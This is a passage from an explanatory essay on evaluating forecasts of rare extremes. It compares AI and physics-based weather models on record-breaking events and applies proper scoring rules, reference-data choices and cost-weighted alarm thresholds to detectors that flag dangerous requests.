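
In *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues ran a similar simulation with 10,000 outcomes. A forecast with a large constant bias had a mean squared error of 6.96, against 0.67 for the best forecast, but on the largest 5% of outcomes the biased forecast had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. If people judge forecasters only after disasters, always predicting disaster becomes a sensible strategy. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday. If the manager checks the sales forecast only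 on such days, it will seem too low even if it is right on average.

The effect is weaker when most of the variation is predictable. If $P$ had nine times the variance of $U$, the forecast would average 3.6 on days with an outcome of 4.

### Do AI weather models have a ceiling?

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, a physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. A record was any value beyond the 1979–2017 extreme for the same place and calendar month. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can produce many heat records at neighbouring places.

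The AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES across all weather, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking events at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made). The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have trouble extrapolating. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang describes them as behaving "as if they had an implicit ceiling".

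Baste and colleagues could calculate their river model's ceiling from its weights. Zhang and colleagues inferred a ceiling from the pattern of errors, but *Beyond the record* points out that the selection effect can produce the same pattern. The three AI models learned to minimise average error, so they predict something close to the average of the possible futures, like $P$ in the example. Such a forecast will fall further short as the observed extreme grows, whether or not the model can extrapolate. It will also predict too few extremes. In the example, the outcome exceeds 4 about once in 430 days, but $P$ does so only about once in 32,000 days.

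The objection explains the AI models' errors better than it explains HRES's advantage. HRES simulates one possible future, which in the example means adding a random $U'$ to $P$. Such a forecast predicts extremes at the right frequency, but on days when the outcome is 4, it also averages only 2. Its mean squared error on those days is 5.5, compared with 4.5 for $P$. Something other than selection must therefore have helped HRES. It may have exaggerated extremes somewhat, or the AI models may have a real weakness.

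Zhang and colleagues also knew about the selection effect and ran two checks that avoid it. They compared precision at equal recall, and they compared an operational version of GraphCast with HRES on cases where both had forecast a record. HRES did better in both checks. A stronger objection to their results is about the data they used as ground truth.

### Scores that keep every case

A fairer test uses forecasts that give probabilities and a score that counts every case. A score is *proper* if forecasters can't expect to improve it by reporting anything other than the true probabilities. The simplest is the Brier score, $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability of an event and $o$ is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the true probability is 10%, an honest forecast has an expected score of

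$$0.1 \times (0.1-1)^2 + 0.9 \times (0.1-0)^2 = 0.09,$$

while a forecast of certain disaster has an expected score of 0.9. If we count only the days when disaster struck, the honest forecast scores 0.81 and the alarmist gets a perfect 0.

The Brier score ignores how extreme the event was. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score takes this into account by adding up the Brier scores for every level above a threshold $t$:

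$$S_t = \int_t^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz.$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most $z$, and $\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if the actual outcome $y$ was at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the old record is 40°C, and that tomorrow has a 20% chance of reaching 43°C and an 80% chance of reaching only 38°C:

| Forecast | Score if it reaches 38°C | Score if it reaches 43°C | Expected score |
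|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of 43°C, otherwise 38°C | 0.12 | 1.92 | 0.48 |
| 43°C for certain | 3 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 38°C for certain | 0 | 3 | 0.6 |

The honest forecast has the best expected score, even though the alarmist one scores better whenever the record is broken. The threshold must be set in advance. Lerch and colleagues explain that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper, because forecasters can then improve their scores by exaggerating the probability of heavily weighted outcomes.

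### What the newer ensembles can do

*Beyond the record* uses these scores to compare four AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. The AI ensembles produce many possible futures instead of one average. Measured against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, all four had better threshold-weighted scores than the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records at every lead time tested. Two days ahead, the improvement was 18% to 34% for heat and 34% to 41% for cold. Ten days ahead, it was 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold.

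Three of the four models also did better than the physics-based ensemble on wind records, but two of them lost that advantage on the most extreme records at longer lead times. The fourth, a small model called GenCast-mini, did worse than the ensemble on wind throughout.

For heat, the AI ensembles' advantage over the physics-based ensemble grew as the threshold moved further beyond the old record, reaching 55% to 62% two days ahead. This is less impressive than it sounds, because only 28 cases went that far and the physics-based ensemble forecast such heat about eight times too often. Even at the level of the old record, about 99% of the improvement by WeatherNext 2, an AI ensemble, came from cases where no record was broken. Avoiding false alarms is a real skill, but it doesn't show that the model is better at recognising a coming record. The evidence for cold is stronger, since all four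 AI ensembles also scored better on the deepest cold records that occurred.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, studied heat in the same year. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures, depending on the lead time, were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble. For two AI ensembles, it was between 9% and 21%. An ensemble with far too wide a range of forecasts would also do well on this measure, but the AI ensembles predicted records about as often as they occurred.

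A simple statistical correction, fitted to earlier forecasts, reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure to between 9% and 16%, so many of its misses came from errors that are easy to correct. For forecasts three days ahead, the correction improved the ensemble's Brier score for records by 14%. The AI ensembles' scores were 21% and 24% better than that of the uncorrected forecasts.

For about 90% of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025, the AI model FGN, which is behind WeatherNext 2, gave the storm's true position a higher probability than the physics-based ensemble did, according to *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*. But FGN underestimated peak winds, and the physics-based ensemble's wind forecasts were closer to the reference. The researchers chose storms that had reached hurricane strength, which would make any forecast look too weak. However, both models were tested on the same storms, so selection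 doesn't obviously explain the difference between them. The study also didn't score cases without a cyclone, so it can't show how often each model predicted a storm that never formed.

Zhang and colleagues have shown that the three older AI models forecast too few records, and that the records they do forecast are too weak. The replies show that newer AI ensembles can match or beat a leading physics-based ensemble on many records, especially temperature records. Wessel and colleagues say that this doesn't rule out limits to extrapolation.

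### Why a local record is a weak test of extrapolation

A record temperature in London may be ordinary in Seville, and a global model has trained on data from both cities. *Beyond the record* points out that a new local record may resemble conditions the model has seen elsewhere, and that the atmosphere can be in an unfamiliar state without breaking any record. The version of GraphCast that Zhang and colleagues tested on 2020 had also trained on 2018 and 2019, so some of the events counted as records may not have exceeded the values in its training data for the same location.

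Removing all strong tropical cyclones from FourCastNet's training data was a much stricter test than scoring a model on local records. Testing on local records is more like removing the cyclones from only one ocean, which harmed the forecasts far less. Success on local records is therefore weak evidence that a model would recognise a kind of event missing from its whole training set. Failure is also hard to interpret, because the training data may have included relevant examples from elsewhere.

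### When the reference data decide the winner

Nobody knows the exact temperature everywhere on Earth, so researchers score forecasts against an estimate. One common choice is ERA5, and another is the set of starting conditions for HRES. *Beyond the record* revisits the older AI models on a coarser grid and scores the same two-day forecasts against both. In this table of typical errors (root mean squared), ERA5 determines which cases count as records in every row:

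| Records and reference data | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, ERA5 (°C) | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Heat, HRES starting conditions (°C) | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| Wind, ERA5 (m/s) | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Wind, HRES starting conditions (m/s) | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

On heat records, HRES has the largest error when scored against one reference and the smallest when scored against the other, even though the forecasts and chosen events are the same. On wind records, it has the smallest error against both, which supports Zhang and colleagues.

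In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5, and HRES against its own starting conditions. This is standard practice, because it avoids penalising a model for differences between the two datasets. In the table, the error on heat records is 0.87 for HRES and about 1.4 for the AI models. But Zhang and colleagues selected the events using ERA5, and the selection effect applies to datasets too. Where ERA5 shows a record, its estimate is more likely than usual to be too high, so the other dataset will tend to show a milder value. Zhang and colleagues noticed such a difference and suggested selection as a possible cause. HRES may therefore have had slightly easier targets. When its starting conditions are used to select the events as well as to score it, its error on heat records rises to 1.16, which closes about half of the gap.

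The choice of reference data also affects the newer ensembles' scores. With the HRES starting conditions as the truth, three of the four AI ensembles in *Beyond the record* generally did worse than the physics-based one when the threshold was the old heat record. Wessel and colleagues found about 623,000 record-breaking cases for 2022 in ERA5 and 796,000 in the HRES starting conditions, but only 317,000 in both. The AI ensembles they tested had been adjusted to the HRES data, and lost much of their advantage when ERA5 was the truth. The researchers therefore also compared the forecasts with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, where the AI ensembles' Brier scores for heat records were 7% to 19% better than the physics-based ensemble's. The stations aren't a fully independent check, because both datasets use their measurements.

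A detector of dangerous requests is scored against reviewers' labels, and reviewers can disagree. Suppose two teams each mark twenty requests as severe but agree on only ten. A detector that has learned the first team's view might catch all twenty of that team's severe requests but only the ten shared ones from the second team's list. Its recall would then be 100% on the first team's labels and 50% on the second's. A company comparing two detectors should therefore score both with the same labels, preferably from reviewers who labelled neither detector's training data.

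### The same forecasts with different alarm costs

A forecast of a record is a kind of alarm, so the weather dispute also shows what happens when people compare detectors by their misses alone. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, counted the misses and false alarms of HRES and three AI models in 2022. The Zhang on this team is the lead author of the disputed study. For every 100 heat records that occurred, their figures imply the following:

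| | HRES | Aurora (AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Records caught | 53 | 27 |
| Records missed | 47 | 73 |
| False alarms | 99 | 11 |

HRES is clearly better if we look only at the records. But if a miss is $c$ times as bad as a false alarm, the total penalty is $47c+99$ for HRES and $73c+11$ for Aurora, so HRES is better overall only if $c$ is more than about 3.4.

A single score can hide a choice about how heavily to penalise false alarms relative to misses. Biegert and colleagues used several scores, and one of them, a threshold-weighted squared error, favoured the AI models at longer lead times. It penalises a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size, although for most disaster warnings a miss is worse. They caution that this ratio comes from the formula and is not an estimate of real consequences.

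Biegert and colleagues also measured how informative the forecasts were separately from how well their levels matched reality. All four models contained roughly the same information about extremes, and most of the differences in score came from the levels. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) finds that AI forecasts have greater potential accuracy on record-breaking events once every model is given the same statistical correction. A user who finds that Aurora misses too many heat records could therefore lower the forecast temperature that triggers an alarm.

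### Joining severe recall with false alarms

A detector that flags everything has a recall of 100% on severe cases. Legrand, Naveau and Oesting (2021), in *Evaluation of binary classifiers for asymptotically dependent and independent extremes*, call this the "crying wolf" classifier, and its opposite, which never raises an alarm, "always optimistic". To give both a bad score, they propose

$$R = \frac{\text{misses}+\text{false alarms}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}+\text{false alarms}}.$$

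The optimist scores 1, and the classifier that always raises an alarm scores almost 1 when events are rare. But $R$ counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. A detector that catches all twenty of the company's severe requests with 3,960 false alarms scores 0.995. One that catches only five, with five false alarms, scores 0.8, which counts as much better because lower scores are better, though the company would surely prefer the first detector.

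Three other measures suit the company better. It can report the recall on severe requests at a fixed low false positive rate. It can average that recall over a range of low false positive rates, which gives a *partial AUC*. Or it can weight each kind of mistake by the harm it does and add up the total. Suppose two detectors perform as follows on the twenty severe and 396,000 harmless requests. The AUC figures are based on straight lines between the points shown, and the harm totals are based on the earlier assumption that missing a severe request does 1,000 units of harm.

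| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Severe recall at a false positive rate of 0.1% | 60% | 30% |
| Severe recall at 1% | 70% | 80% |
| Severe recall at 10% | 75% | 100% |
| Average recall from 0% to 1% (partial AUC) | 61.5% | 51% |
| Full AUC | 0.859 | 0.986 |
| Lowest cost at these three rates, at 1 unit per false alarm | 8,396 | 7,960 |
| Lowest cost at these three rates, at 10 units per false alarm | 11,960 | 17,960 |

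B has a much higher full AUC than A, but most of its lead comes from false positive rates above 10%, where the detector would wrongly flag more than 39,600 requests. A has the higher partial AUC, even though B catches more severe requests at a false positive rate of 1%, the highest rate the partial AUC covers. The partial AUC is useful when the company hasn't yet decided how many false alarms it can handle. Once it has decided, recall at the chosen false positive rate is easier to interpret.

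Costs answer the practical question most directly, and they also determine when to raise an alarm. If $p$ is the probability that a request is severe, flagging it is worthwhile when

$$p \times \text{cost of a miss} > (1-p) \times \text{cost of a false alarm}.$$

Suppose ten people send the same question about a pathogen and one of them is planning an attack. The correct probability is 0.1 for all ten. An investigator who looks only at the attacker's request might conclude that the detector failed because it gave such a low score. But if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should flag anything above about 0.001. If a request that scored 0.1 wasn't flagged, the threshold was too high. This rule requires calibrated scores, which a detector trained without severe cases may not produce, so the company should also check recall at its chosen false positive rate.

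The weakness of the cost measure is that somebody has to choose how many units each type of error adds. At one unit per false alarm, B's total is 436 units lower than A's, but one more miss by B among the twenty severe requests would add 1,000 units and reverse the ranking.
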